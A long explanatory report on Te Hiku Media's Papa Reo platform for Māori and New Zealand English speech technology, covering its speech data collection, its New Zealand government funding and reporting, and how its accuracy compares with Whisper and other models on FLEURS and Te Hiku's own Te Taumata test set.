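# Papa Reo, Te Hiku Media's Māori language technology platform, and its New Zealand government funding

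## Te Hiku Media, the Māori language and the tools on the platform

Papa Reo is a set of language tools for te reo Māori, the Māori language, and for English as New Zealanders speak it. Te Hiku Media, a charitable broadcaster in the Far North of New Zealand, builds and runs it with NZ$13 million that the government awarded in 2019. Other software can send a recording to Papa Reo through an application programming interface (API) and get text back.

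Te reo Māori is an official language of New Zealand. *Towards Automatic Marking of Pepeha* (Watson, Allen and colleagues, 2023) reports that 7.9 percent of the country's 5.2 million people speak it "fairly well". *Fit for our purpose, not yours* (Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of highly proficient speakers at about 71,000. The language declined fastest between 1900 and 1950, after long efforts to replace it with English, and Māori have worked to revive it since the 1970s.

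### From tribal radio to a speech collection

Te Hiku Media, formally Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika, is based in the town of Kaitaia and belongs collectively to five iwi (tribes, or extended kinship groups): Ngāti Kuri, Te Aupōuri, Ngāi Takoto, Te Rarawa and Ngāti Kahu. Its own history, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), gives 10 December 1990 as the founding date. *Partnership for Papa Reo* (2019), by Te Hiku's technical partner Dragonfly Data Science, gives 1991, as do some of Te Hiku's press releases.

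Te Hiku Media began as one of the country's iwi (tribal) radio stations, of which there were 21 in 2021. An early programme, Te Hāora o te Reo ("the Māori language hour"), consisted of interviews with elders who were native speakers. The subjects varied, but the main purpose was to let listeners hear how the elders spoke. Staff also took tape recorders, and later video cameras, to community meetings and the openings of ancestral houses. Over three decades, these recordings grew into what Te Hiku's staff call the largest archive in the tribal radio network.

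On 30 May 2013 elders and other native speakers met at Mahimaru Marae, a communal meeting place, and passed two resolutions that began the station's move to digital media. *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, a post by Lee on the chip maker NVIDIA's blog, quotes Keoni Mahelona, Te Hiku's chief technology officer, as saying that the elders wanted the stories online, not "on cassettes in boxes". One practical reason was that 84 percent of the members of the five iwi live outside the Far North. The large commercial platforms require users to sign over certain rights in what they upload, so Te Hiku built its own website for the material, tehiku.nz, which opened in 2014. The archive includes about 1,000 hours of native speakers, some of them born in the late nineteenth century.

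Recordings without transcripts are hard to search and learn from. In 2017 Te Hiku started a project to transcribe video interviews with elders and tag phrases unique to the region. The staff found the work laborious and wanted a computer to do the first draft.

That became Kōrero Māori ("speak Māori"). It grew out of student internships that Te Hiku and Te Pūnaha Matatini, a New Zealand research centre, funded in the summer of 2016–17. The Ministry of Māori Development's Ka Hao Fund, which supports Māori media and technology, paid for the project from 2018, and Dragonfly supplied data science. Two more interns spent the summer of 2017–18 collecting written Māori, as they recount in Te Pūnaha Matatini's *Te Reo Māori in New Zealand Parliament* (2018). A speech recogniser of that period needed such text for its language model, the component that estimates which words are likely to follow one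 another. It also needed recorded speech for its acoustic model, which links sounds to letters.

Volunteers supplied the recordings by reading sentences aloud on a website or in an app. Mahelona told the Northern Advocate, a regional newspaper, that the first days had brought 400 users and one hour of recordings, and that a good acoustic model would need about 200 hours. Peter-Lucas Jones, who heads Te Hiku, explained the project on the radio in 95bFM's *Māori Voice Recognition* (2018), dated 7 March. The team ran a competition with a $5,000 prize for the community group that submitted the most recordings. Performing-arts troupes and canoe-racing teams joined in, and one educator, Te Mihinga Komen, recorded 4,000 phrases alone, according to *Chicken-and-egg problem* (2022).

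The usual figure for the result, about 300 hours in ten days, comes from Te Hiku's own staff. *Kaitiakitanga*, their conference talk (Duncan, Jones and colleagues, 2019), reported "more than 300 hours of labeled corpus in ten days". According to the NVIDIA article, more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases. That works out at five or six seconds a phrase, which is plausible for a short sentence. Watson and colleagues, two of whom work at Te Hiku, instead report 400 hours from 2,200 speakers. People probably went on recording after the ten days, and some who signed up may never have recorded anything. The wording was much less varied than the voices. Watson and colleagues count only 5,000 unique sentences, so volunteers must have read each one about forty times on average.

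Trust helped Te Hiku to get so many recordings so quickly. Komen recalled the station telling contributors that they would still own their audio and that it would look after the recordings as kaitiaki, or guardians. That promise is based on kaitiakitanga (guardianship), which here means looking after data and tools for the people they come from, instead of owning them, and following tikanga (Māori customs and protocols) in deciding who may use them. Kaitiakitanga is part of a broader principle, Māori data sovereignty, under which Māori should control data that come from or concern them. Waatea News (2026) describes this as governing information about Māori people, culture and resources "in ways that recognise Māori rights and decision-making authority". Te Hiku fears that companies will collect Māori speech, train software on it and sell the product back to Māori. In response, it has written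 a family of Kaitiakitanga Licenses, whose conditions also apply to Papa Reo.

### Why the language is hard for a computer

Speech recognition software converts recorded speech into text. To learn to do this, it needs labelled data, which is audio paired with an exact transcript. During training, the model predicts the text of a recording, and a procedure measures how much the prediction differs from the transcript, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference. The model needs many hours of recordings, covering many voices, before it can handle speech from people who aren't in the training data.

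English has plenty of such examples. A low-resource language has too little recorded or written data for the usual methods. Most languages are low-resource, and Duncan, Leoni and colleagues note that research concentrates on about 20 of more than 7,000 languages. Māori had no alphabet until the early 1800s, and pressure to speak English then reduced the number of people who could write or record in Māori. Watson and colleagues describe an experiment that had under four hours of Māori speech for training, more than half of it from one speaker. They judged its results promising but concluded that it needed much more data.

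Te Hiku had plenty of audio, but too little of it was labelled. Mahelona and Jones (2020), in *Indigenous ASR*, name the shortage of labels as a primary obstacle for Indigenous communities. *The Development of a Labelled te reo Māori-English Bilingual Corpus* (2022), which researchers prepared in consultation with Te Hiku, likewise identifies annotation as the main difficulty with Māori data. The station wanted a speech recogniser to produce transcripts, but needed transcripts to build one. Having volunteers read sentences aloud from a screen avoided this problem, because each recording already had its transcript.

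Te Hiku trained its first model on nearly 400 hours of these readings, using DeepSpeech, free software from Mozilla. DeepSpeech used a recurrent neural network, which processes a recording in sequence and carries information from each step to the next. The station then used the model to speed up the transcription of its archive. A staff member still transcribed, a senior language expert reviewed the work, and the two settled doubtful passages together, following written rules for spelling, numbers and how to divide speech into utterances.

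Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) report in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* that the training data had grown to about 5,000 hours by 2024. The team had also moved to a Conformer, a newer design that combines analysis of short stretches of sound with attention to the whole recording. The model handles both Māori and New Zealand English and has about 120 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers), compared with 1,550 million in the large version of Whisper, OpenAI's general-purpose speech recogniser. Te Hiku trained it from scratch on its own data, partly because it believes data sovereignty requires it to use only recordings that people gave with permission.

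### Counting errors

The standard yardstick for a recogniser is the word error rate. A person first writes down exactly what the speaker said. A program then lines this up with the computer's transcript and counts the wrong words (substitutions), the missing words (deletions) and the added words (insertions):

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

If a speaker says "Ko Tūtahi tonu te whare" ("The meeting house is Tūtahi Tonu") and the computer returns "Kua Tūtahi te whare nei", it has substituted "kua" for "ko", deleted "tonu" and inserted "nei". Three errors in a five-word sentence give a word error rate of 60 percent. A lower rate is better, and the rate can exceed 100 percent because a transcript can contain any number of added words.

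Word error rate counts all errors equally, which was a problem for Te Hiku. In the Far North, native speakers commonly pronounce "wh" as "h", so that "whakarongo" (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo", although the spelling does not change. Leoni and colleagues had a trial model with a better overall word error rate that began to split such words, turning "whakamua" (forward) into the meaningless "haka mua". The same model sometimes confused "ko" with "kua". The team was prepared to release a model that confused "ko" with "kua", because either word left a grammatical sentence. It refused to release one that split the "wh" words, because a recogniser that garbled the local way of speaking would have failed the five iwi it was for.

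The team suspected that the fault came from 930 hours of English audio it had added to the training data. In English an "h" sound normally goes with a written "h", and the extra examples may have strengthened that link and weakened the regional Māori one. The team fixed the fault by adding about 90 hours of Kōrero Māori recordings from 2018, which had a good deal of regional variation, and more than 500 hours of artificially assembled speech that mixed the two languages.

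### The tools

The platform's main tool is speech recognition, which covers Māori, New Zealand English and speech that switches between them. Māori speakers often switch between the two, and software for a single language handles this badly. Time alignment links the text to points in the recording, so that a caption can appear as the speaker says the words or a researcher can jump to a particular phrase. Language detection identifies which language a stretch of speech is in.

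Te Hiku has also made a synthetic voice that reads written Māori aloud. The station's claims to have made the first Māori synthetic voice and the first Māori speech recogniser both need qualification. Watson and colleagues list a 1992 recogniser that gave feedback on word pronunciation, a text-to-speech system from about ten years later and a second synthetic voice some two decades after that. They single out Te Hiku for the size of its speech collection, in a field where everyone else had worked with very little recorded speech. The voice may be less open to outside developers than the other tools, since the public description of the API mentions only recognition and alignment.

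For pronunciation feedback, unlike transcription, the software is given the intended text as well as a sound file. Māori spelling is almost phonetic, so the engine, Arero, can work out the expected sounds from the letters, treating "ng" and "wh" as single sounds and a diphthong such as "au" as two vowels in a row. It then scores how well the recording fits each sound and returns the scores in JSON, a plain format that other programs can read. A display can colour each letter by its score, and Watson and colleagues used purple above 0.9 and red below 0.5. The boundary between good and poor pronunciation is still unsettled. Even the model recording that students were supposed to imitate had a fair amount of red, and across 304 student recordings Arero's total scores correlated only weakly with the human markers' scores.

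### What happens in one request

The New Zealand Institute of Language, Brain and Behaviour (NZILBB), a university research institute, has a public Java library called *Papa Reo* that handles communication with the API. Its code shows developers how the API behaves. The program first sets an access token, a string of characters that identifies an approved user. Even the library's automated tests need a valid token.

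For a short utterance there is little more to do. The program opens a sound file, passes it to the transcription function and gets the text back as the direct reply. A long recording takes more time to process than a program can reasonably spend waiting on one reply, so the work goes in stages:

1. The program sends the sound file and receives a task ID, much like a ticket number.
2. It sends the task ID back to ask how the work is going. The answer "PENDING" or "STARTED" means that the transcript is not ready.
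3. It waits, for one second in NZILBB's example, and asks again.
4. When the task has finished, it uses the same ID to download the transcript and saves it.

The transcript comes as a VTT file, a common caption format that gives the start and end times of each piece of text. This time alignment lets a video player show the transcript as subtitles without further work.

### Two apps on the same base

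Most people use Papa Reo through an app and never handle an API token. Kaituhi is a transcription website that the University of Otago describes to its staff and students as a tool for audio and video in Māori and New Zealand English. Under Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, the site passes users' data to the Papa Reo API for speech recognition and language detection. Te Hiku's staff also use Kaituhi. To find out why the speech recognition model lost text when the speaker changed, they uploaded four-minute radio news segments, compared Kaituhi's transcripts with corrected ones, and built a 60-minute test set from the material.

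Rongo, released in 2022, teaches pronunciation. According to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media Launch ‘Rongo’ To Support The Correct Pronunciation*, it has 24 lessons of increasing difficulty. The learner hears a phrase and repeats it, and the app immediately approves the attempt or points out a word that needs practice. Te Mātāwai, which funds Māori language revival, supported the app separately from the Papa Reo grant. Jones said fear of mispronunciation was the reason for making Rongo, because some learners feel judged when they get a word wrong and the app lets them practise alone.

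Here the Papa Reo software detects speech and scores pronunciation on the phone itself. Te Hiku Media receives a recording only if the learner chooses to share it. A shared recording comes with its scores and the learner's progress, and Te Hiku Media may use it to improve its pronunciation and recognition models. Piki, a later dictation app for people who write in both languages, also runs entirely on the device, and Te Hiku Media recommends the app to professionals who handle confidential information.

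## The government grant, its aims and what was reported back

The largest grant behind these tools comes from the Strategic Science Investment Fund (SSIF), through which New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) pays for longer-term research programmes. In *Government invests in Te Reo, environmental data research*, a release published by Scoop, then research minister Megan Woods described the grant round as the fund's first investment in data science alone. The two goals listed on MBIE's *Data Science platform* page are for New Zealand to have enough advanced data science capability to develop useful new techniques, and for the country to benefit from the investment. Neither goal concerns language revival, so Te Hiku had to win the money as a data science project.

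### The award

Te Hiku and Dragonfly announced the award on 23 October 2019. It is worth $13 million over seven years, an average of about $1.9 million a year. Papa Reo is one of four data science programmes that share $49 million between 2020 and 2027, and it receives about 27 percent of the total. RNZ's *Digital platform to ease access of te reo Māori* (2019), published the next morning, gives $49 million as the size of the whole Strategic Science Investment Fund (SSIF), but that sum covers only the data science programmes.

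Universities lead the other three:

- Data Science for Aquaculture, at Victoria University of Wellington, applies machine learning to shellfish and fish farming, including breeding and the prediction of disease.
- TAIAO, at the University of Waikato, develops methods for environmental data that arrive in a continuous stream, such as rain radar scans.
- Beyond Prediction, at the University of Auckland, develops transparent methods for the life and social sciences. University of Auckland's *Major funding boost for data science* (2019) puts its grant at $10 million.

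Papa Reo was the only successful bid from outside the universities, according to RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024), a release about a later partnership with Te Hiku. Woods said the four projects "were chosen on excellence". Neither her release nor MBIE's page includes the assessors' scores or the losing bidders' names, so outsiders cannot tell how close the contest was.

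Te Hiku had a record to show the assessors. Its announcement on Scoop, *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform*, traces that record back to 2015, when a Vision Mātauranga Capability Fund placement brought in Mahelona, an engineer and physicist, to build up the station's scientific skills. Ka Hao then funded Kōrero Māori, and by 2019 Te Hiku had a working Māori speech recogniser.

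### What Te Hiku promised

Te Hiku's statement of aims, which MBIE published, describes a "multilingual language platform" that would let New Zealanders use technology in the language they speak or would like to speak. The programme would start with te reo Māori and New Zealand English, then "extend into the Pacific and work with Samoan and Hawaiian communities".

The tools would also handle speech that switches language mid-sentence. Te Hiku's example is asking a phone to "find a choice as kai of panipopo". "Choice as" is New Zealand slang for excellent, kai is Māori for food, and panipopo are Samoan coconut buns. A recogniser built only for English would try to match "kai" and "panipopo" to English words.

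The most ambitious scientific aim was to develop methods reusable for other low-resource languages. Te Hiku argued that the shortage of data was shutting speakers of minority languages out of digital life. If the team could get good results from less data, a community with a few thousand speakers might be able to build its own tools.

The announcements name four outside partners. Dragonfly Data Science, which had worked on Kōrero Māori, would supply machine learning and statistics. Overseas expertise would come from Cambridge University's Speech Group, academics at Oxford and the machine learning group at Mozilla, the non-profit company behind the Firefox browser. Universities would supervise PhD students and postdoctoral researchers on the project, in line with MBIE's goal of building the country's skills.

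Woods's release referred to "teaching Siri to speak Te Reo", and RNZ reported that the platform would digitise 25 years of archives and lead to chatbots, games and live captions. *Teaching the machines to speak* (Harley, 2025) reports that Te Hiku had already digitised thousands of hours of audio by 2017. Te Hiku's own statement to MBIE mentions neither Siri nor an archive. It also contains no targets for accuracy, number of users or number of languages, and no dates for any stage before the end of the seven years, so it is hard to tell at any point whether the project is on schedule.

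### The annual updates

MBIE's page has three updates from Papa Reo, for 2021/22, 2022/23 and 2023/24. The team calls 2021/22 its second year, which makes 2026/27 the seventh and last. As of April 2026, the page had no update for the first year or for any year after 2023/24, so the public reports cover three of the seven years.

In 2021/22 the team mostly built capacity. It installed a server in Kaitaia, which it described as one of the fastest AI servers in the country, and named it Ōrongonui after the phase of the moon on the day it was switched on. The server let the team try out ideas without renting computing time. The team also hired data scientists, developers and engineers, put a new Māori synthetic voice into service, launched Rongo and reduced the error rate of its first recogniser. It gave university researchers access to tools and data, and supported undergraduate internships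 and postgraduate projects.

The main result of 2022/23 was the bilingual recogniser, which Te Hiku released in early 2023. The team told MBIE that it was much more accurate than models from Meta and OpenAI. That claim needs test results to support it. Much of the update is about advocacy. ChatGPT had just appeared, and the team wrote that large technology companies were releasing such models "with abandon and little care for the consequences". Team members spoke about data collection and Indigenous data sovereignty at events hosted by Stanford University's AI institute and the Computing Research Association in the United States. They also joined a task force on inclusive AI.

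The 2023/24 update is the vaguest of the three. Near the start, the team compares its year to the two rocks in a Māori proverb, one in plain view and the other revealed only by the ripples above it. The visible part consisted of an international award for Mahelona and invitations to speak at conferences on copyright, open licensing and digital heritage. For the hidden part, the team mentions continual testing and "incremental steps", but no new tool, language or dataset. Half a sentence about "significant progress", just before the proverb, matches the opening of the aquaculture programme's update word for word, and was evidently pasted there by mistake. This small error was still there in April 2026, which suggests that nobody at the ministry had read the public version closely.

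Updates like these are decent evidence that a product exists, particularly when outsiders can check. Anyone can download Rongo, and other researchers have used the recogniser. The updates are much weaker evidence of quality or use, because the team chooses what to mention and has good reason to please its funder. Papa Reo's three updates don't include user numbers, student numbers or a breakdown of spending. The aquaculture team did report 34 publications and 17 talks in 2023/24, but these figures are little evidence of whether farmers grew more mussels.

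The updates are also not a reliable list of what the $13 million bought, because they include Rongo, an app that Te Mātāwai supported separately. They leave out setbacks, such as the trial model that split the "wh" words, which Leoni and colleagues describe in their workshop paper. They also report that 11 people were working on data science at Te Hiku in 2024. Divided among 11 people, the grant's yearly average is about $170,000 each, which has to cover equipment and partners as well as salaries.

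Te Hiku has done well on the first stage of the plan. People can use the tools for te reo Māori and New Zealand English. Te Hiku has also made real progress on switching between languages for one pair, Māori and English. The updates do not mention any test with a sentence that adds Samoan, like the one about the coconut buns.

The partnerships are harder to trace because none of the three updates names Cambridge, Oxford or Mozilla. The team has also stopped building its recogniser on Mozilla's DeepSpeech. The overseas partners may have helped in ways not mentioned in public summaries of a few paragraphs. The updates confirm that students worked on the project, but not whether any completed a PhD.

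### Hawaiian, Samoan and other languages

Besides Māori, Hawaiian is the only Pacific language in which Te Hiku's work is publicly visible. According to the Māori text of RNZ's 2024 release, Papa Reo had begun to extend to related languages such as Hawaiian. By June of that year, Apple's app store listed Te Hiku Media's *Lauleo*, an app that records people reading Hawaiian sentences aloud.

The main recording campaign took place in early 2025. *UH Hilo Hawaiian language college turns to AI* (Enright, 2025) describes a partnership between Te Hiku, the Hawaiian language college at the University of Hawaiʻi at Hilo, the school network Kanaeokana and Awaiaulu, a group that works to make older Hawaiian knowledge accessible. The need was much the same as in Kaitaia. Larry Kimura, a professor at the college, said transcribing one hour of archive speech took about 30 hours of work because each recording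 goes through several drafts.

Ordinary phone software was little help in transcribing Hawaiian. Kamehameha Schools' *Lend your leo to new ʻōiwi-run app meant to amplify 'ōlelo Hawaiʻi* (2025) describes a speaker who began a sentence with "E hele ana au" ("I am going"), which a phone transcribed as "Hey Helena, oh you".

Lauleo closely follows the method of Kōrero Māori. From 23 February to 2 March 2025, teams of four or more competed to read the most sentences, for a first prize of $5,000. Reviewers listened to the recordings and approved them, and a team had to reach four hours to qualify for the main prizes. Mahelona, who is Hawaiian, expected Hawaiian to need an effort similar to the one that produced over 300 hours of Māori. Reaching 300 hours would take 75 teams reading the four-hour minimum. Te Hiku built the technology and holds the recordings under the same principle of guardianship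 that it applies to Māori data.

The organisers hoped to complete the first Hawaiian speech-to-text tool in 2025, but there is no public sign that they have released one. "First" needs some qualification, because other researchers had already worked on the problem. *Mai Ho`omāuna i ka `Ai* (Chaparala, Zarrella et al., 2024) combined OpenAI's Whisper with a separate language model trained on about 1.5 million words of Hawaiian text. The language model rescored Whisper's possible transcripts by how plausible they were as Hawaiian, which reduced the word error rate by a small but statistically significant amount. Two of the paper's co-authors, Kimura and Bruce Torres Fischer, a digital archivist at the college, later took part in Lauleo. The earlier work used existing text and a large company's model, whereas Lauleo is collecting new speech for a model that the community can control.

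It isn't clear how much of Lauleo the New Zealand grant paid for. Lauleo's backers include Kamehameha Schools and Kanaeokana, and neither American account of the campaign mentions MBIE.

Mahelona's estimate is also relevant to the aim of finding methods that need less data. If Hawaiian, a close relative of Māori, still needs about as many recordings as Māori did in 2018, then Te Hiku has so far passed on a good way to collect speech more than a way to need less of it. Still, 300 hours is far less than the roughly 5,000 that Te Hiku's own model had used by 2024. A Hawaiian tool that worked well on 300 hours would be an advance, but there is no finished tool to test yet.

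There is even less evidence of work on Samoan. Te Hiku named the language in its original plan, but there is no public record of a Samoan tool, dataset or recording campaign from the station. As late as November 2025, Harley described the project's first stage as focused on te reo Māori, with methods "designed to support" Hawaiian and Samoan, which is close to what Te Hiku had promised six years earlier. Evidence is also limited for Indigenous languages outside the Pacific. The team has told many audiences about its approach, but no other community appears to have released a speech recogniser built with Papa Reo.

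### A second grant, for climate research

In 2023 Te Hiku won a smaller award from the Endeavour Fund, another competitive MBIE research fund. MBIE lists the contract at $999,999 for two years from 1 October 2023, with Mahelona as science leader. It added about $500,000 a year to Te Hiku's research income, a little over a quarter of what Papa Reo receives in an average year.

The project was meant to help people who have to plan for climate change and want to draw on both mātauranga Māori (Māori knowledge) and published science. Much of that Māori knowledge is in te reo Māori, and Te Hiku pointed out that researchers had no software for combining it with published science. Te Hiku proposed to adapt its bilingual transcription tool to the vocabulary of climate research and explore a shared platform where communities and officials could analyse material in both languages.

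This is an example of further research building on Papa Reo's output, which was one of MBIE's aims for its data science funding. It is unclear how far the project got. The contract should have ended by October 2025, but MBIE's page contains only the original plan.

### After 2027

Neither MBIE nor Te Hiku appears to have announced what will pay for Papa Reo once the SSIF grant runs out. The government is reorganising its science funding. MBIE's *Transition Research Fund 2027* page describes a new fund worth up to $84.8 million a year, which replaces future rounds of two contestable research funds, the Endeavour Fund and the Marsden Fund. The page does not mention the SSIF. Existing contracts continue as agreed, so the change does not shorten or renew Papa Reo's grant.

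Te Hiku could apply to the new fund like any other eligible applicant. MBIE does not list Te Hiku by name in its proposal limits, so it may submit up to three proposals in each category. Programmes is the category closest to the present grant. These awards last five years and are worth at least $1 million a year, according to MBIE's *June 2026 Science, Innovation & Technology Reforms webinar frequently asked questions* (2026). MBIE expects to fund about 15 of them for a total of $31.7 million a year, or roughly $2.1 million each, slightly more than Papa Reo gets now. The smaller Projects awards, at $1.5 million over three years, would replace only about a quarter of Papa Reo's yearly income.

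Papa Reo's subject matter could be a bigger obstacle than the size of the awards. MBIE's *Transition Research Fund Investment Plan 2027* requires every proposal to fit one of four "pillars": technology, primary industries, the environment, or health and society. Language revival seems to belong under health and society, where MBIE plans to fund only one Programme, at $1.6 million a year. MBIE plans to fund five Programmes under technology, at a combined $11.2 million a year, but advanced technology research under that pillar must focus on economic growth through the technology sector. Te Hiku would probably have to present Papa Reo as a marketable product or compete with medical research for the single health and society place. However, the targets are indicative, and MBIE says it will take Māori-led research into account where relevant.

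Te Hiku may be able to get funding elsewhere. A new body, the New Zealand Institute for Advanced Technology, will run its own funding platforms, and Te Hiku already draws on money for Māori language revival. Registrations for Programmes close on 9 December 2026, decisions follow in August 2027 and contracts begin on 1 October. If the SSIF money stops when the government's financial year ends in June 2027, Te Hiku would have to cover three months from other income even if its Programmes bid succeeded.

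## How accurate the speech recognition is in tests

The most widely quoted figure for Te Hiku's speech recognition is 92 percent accuracy in te reo Māori. It comes from Lee's post for NVIDIA, whose chips and software Te Hiku used to build the model. Lee also reports 82 percent for speech that mixes Māori and English, but doesn't say which recordings were used to test the model. If accuracy means 100 minus the word error rate, as it usually does, the software makes about 8 errors in every 100 words of Māori and 18 in every 100 words of mixed speech.

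Two articles from 2024 repeated the 92 percent figure without adding a new measurement. Scoop applied it to transcription, pronunciation feedback and synthetic speech, and called it the best in the world. But word error rate does not measure how good a synthetic voice sounds, and in the published test of pronunciation, by Watson and colleagues, the software agreed only weakly with human markers. *Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024) repeated the figure and cited Time magazine for Te Hiku's lead over large technology companies.

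Te Hiku also claimed in its 2022/23 update to MBIE that its bilingual model was "at least 50% more accurate" than models from Meta and OpenAI. This could mean half as many errors, one and a half times as many correct words, or an accuracy score 50 percentage points higher. The table shows how many errors per 100 words Te Hiku's model would make under each reading, compared with two hypothetical rival models.

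| Meaning of "50% more accurate" | Rival makes 60 errors | Rival makes 40 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Half as many errors | 30 | 20 |
| 1.5 times the accuracy | 40 | 10 |
| 50 percentage points more accurate | 10 | Impossible |

The closest thing to results behind the 50 percent claim is a comparison in Duncan and colleagues' 2024 paper on a new Māori test set. The timing fits, because the comparison includes a Te Hiku model from June 2023, the last month of the 2022/23 year, and models that OpenAI and Meta had released by then. But the paper doesn't repeat the claim or explain how anyone calculated the figure. Jones separately called 50 percent accuracy "just unacceptable" in RNZ's *Why Google Maps can't pronounce Māori place names*, although he was talking about pronunciation rather than a rival's transcription.

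### Testing Whisper and declining to use it

OpenAI trained Whisper, which it released in September 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. The Māori audio came to 1,381 hours, which is 0.2 percent of the total but more than three times what Te Hiku had for its own first model.

Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, called it ground-breaking that one model could transcribe many languages. The team then fine-tuned Whisper by training the finished model further on a smaller set of Māori and New Zealand English recordings, which it looks after under its Kaitiakitanga License. According to a summary of the post, Best of AI's *openais whisper is another case study in colonisation*, the word error rate fell significantly, and the new version added punctuation and followed the speaker's exact words more closely. The summary does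 not give the error rates before or after fine-tuning, or compare the result with Te Hiku's own recogniser.

Later work makes it plausible that a modest amount of well-labelled Māori speech could greatly improve Whisper's accuracy. In *BuzzASR*, Singh, Yadavalli and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a newer version of Whisper separately for each of 102 languages, using written text and at most 100 hours of public recordings per language. For Māori, the word error rate fell from 40.05 to 19.73 percent.

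Te Hiku still said it would not use such a model in production. Its objection was about consent, so a more accurate Whisper would not have resolved it. Willison (2023), a software developer, quoted the post's main questions on his blog: where the makers of Whisper and similar projects got their Indigenous data, who gave them access, and "who gave them the right to create a derived work". Te Hiku had asked thousands of people for recordings, which it promised to look after. Building on Whisper would have meant relying on 1,381 hours of speech from people nobody had asked, as far as anyone outside OpenAI could tell.

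OpenAI does not seem to have replied, and it did not respond to a reporter's request for comment for Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*, published in April 2023. Jones told the reporter that developers were scraping data from the internet with little regard for bias or intellectual property. He said the technology could help revive Indigenous languages, but that "ultimately, it is up to Māori to decide whether Siri should speak Māori."

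Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts Whisper for download, gave a fuller answer. A user, mmitchell, asked in *Māori language governance & removal* for a version of Whisper retrained without the Māori data. Sanchit Gandhi replied for the site that OpenAI had scraped the Māori audio from the web like the rest, had kept the training data private, and was the only one able to retrain the model. Whisper labels each recording with a language before transcribing it, so as a workaround he suggested that developers block the model from using the Māori label. This stops one copy from producing Māori transcripts, but it doesn't remove what the model learned from the recordings or affect other people's copies.

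Mahelona joined the discussion to say that Te Hiku wanted to know what the data were, where they came from and how OpenAI had obtained them, but was not asking for access to them. He also asked about FLEURS, a public set of recordings on which OpenAI had tested Whisper. Gandhi pointed out that a published paper explained the origin of FLEURS, and that OpenAI had used it only for testing. His answer about its origin was reasonable, but Te Hiku also had doubts about its quality.

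### The Māori in FLEURS

Conneau, Ma and colleagues, mostly researchers at Google, built the set described in *FLEURS* (2022) to help developers work on languages with little data. It has about 12 hours of speech in each of 102 languages. The sentences came from English Wikipedia, and professional translators had already put them into the other languages for an earlier translation test called FLoRes-101. According to *Efficient Compression of Multitask Multilingual Speech Models* (2024), three paid native speakers read each sentence, and paid evaluators then checked the recordings. Because every language has the same sentences, a developer can test one model on all the languages. OpenAI tested Whisper this way, including on Māori, in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), the paper that introduced the model.

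Duncan and colleagues assessed the Māori part as they would a language student's work, and found it poor. The translator used "taumaha" for heavy traffic, but the word describes physical or emotional heaviness, and Māori has other words for congestion. Several sentences follow English word order or misuse the small grammatical words "i", "ki" and "mō", as beginners do. Macrons, the lines that mark long vowels, appear where they don't belong, as in "Ēngari" for "engari" (but). The subject matter is also remote from Māori life, and the text mentions Māori people only four times, always in connection with their arrival in New Zealand about 800 years ago.

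The team heard only four speakers in the recordings and judged that two of them had poor pronunciation. Some speakers also misread the text. In one 15-word stretch quoted in the paper, the speaker gets five words wrong, such as "haehae" for "hiahia" and "kē" for "te". A recogniser that wrote down exactly what this person said would score a word error rate of 33 percent, because the official transcript contains the sentence they were supposed to read. A recogniser that ignored the sound and guessed the most likely sentence could do better. The macron mistakes also distort scores, because a scoring program that doesn't ignore macrons marks a correct "engari" as an error.

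Duncan and colleagues give examples of the faults but do not count how many sentences have each one, so there is no way to tell whether the mistakes add one percentage point or ten to a good model's error rate. The examples do show that a perfect score on FLEURS would not mean perfect Māori, and that small differences between good models on this test mean little.

### A test set from the archive

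Te Hiku made its own test set, Te Taumata, which has about ten and a half hours of recorded speech from 37 people. The set has several parts, which the team can score separately.

The part that matters most to Te Hiku, Native Sound, has four native speakers, all born before 1930, who grew up with little English at home. The team chose some who were used to public speaking, in politics or broadcasting, and some who spoke more informally. Other parts cover younger first-language speakers, many of whom learned Māori in immersion schools, and people who learned it later in life. For New Zealand English, the team chose four men and four women with what it calls "true Kiwi accents", because software trained on other kinds of English often handles these badly.

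Natural switching between Māori and English was the hardest to find. The team concluded that it happens only in speech, and took examples of it from community meetings. Men do most of the speaking at these meetings, so this part has ten men and three women.

The transcripts went through the same review as Te Hiku's training data, and the staff took particular care over where to divide the speech. Older speakers pause in the middle of a thought, which software can mistake for the end of a sentence, and younger speakers run sentences together. Many entries are only a word or two, such as "āe" (yes) from someone agreeing with an interviewer. FLEURS has no conversational speech like this because its speakers read encyclopaedia sentences aloud.

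Duncan and colleagues compare the size of the two sets:

| | Te Taumata | FLEURS (Māori) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 4,835 | 1,211 |
| Different sentences | 4,588 | 421 |
| Words | 89,277 | 30,794 |
| Different words | 6,402 | 2,033 |
| Speakers | 37 | 4 |

The team tested two versions of Whisper, Meta's multilingual model MMS, and its own model as it stood in June 2023 and May 2024. The word error rate of Te Hiku's model had fallen from 27 percent in its first version to 10 percent. That is 90 percent accuracy, slightly below the 92 percent in Lee's post. The two figures may come from different versions of the model or different parts of the test.

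The model steadily improved on the Native Sound recordings but became slightly less accurate on younger first-language speakers and on bilingual speech. Te Hiku accepted this decline because it prioritised the elders' way of speaking.

The model got worse on FLEURS as it got better at Native Sound. Duncan and colleagues suggest that this is because FLEURS has no speakers of that kind, and they see it as more evidence that FLEURS is the wrong test. They may be right, but the same result would also be expected if the model were becoming too specialised in Te Hiku's own archive and coping less well with unfamiliar voices and subjects. Good recordings from another region would help settle which explanation is correct, but Te Taumata can't do that yet. The team acknowledges that the set leans towards the Māori of the Far North and plans to add other dialects.

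Te Hiku has not published Te Taumata because it wants the community to keep control of the recordings. It says that other people working on Māori speech recognition contact it to share tools and test sets. Keeping the test private also prevents companies from training their models on it, but it means outsiders can't check the transcripts or repeat the scoring.

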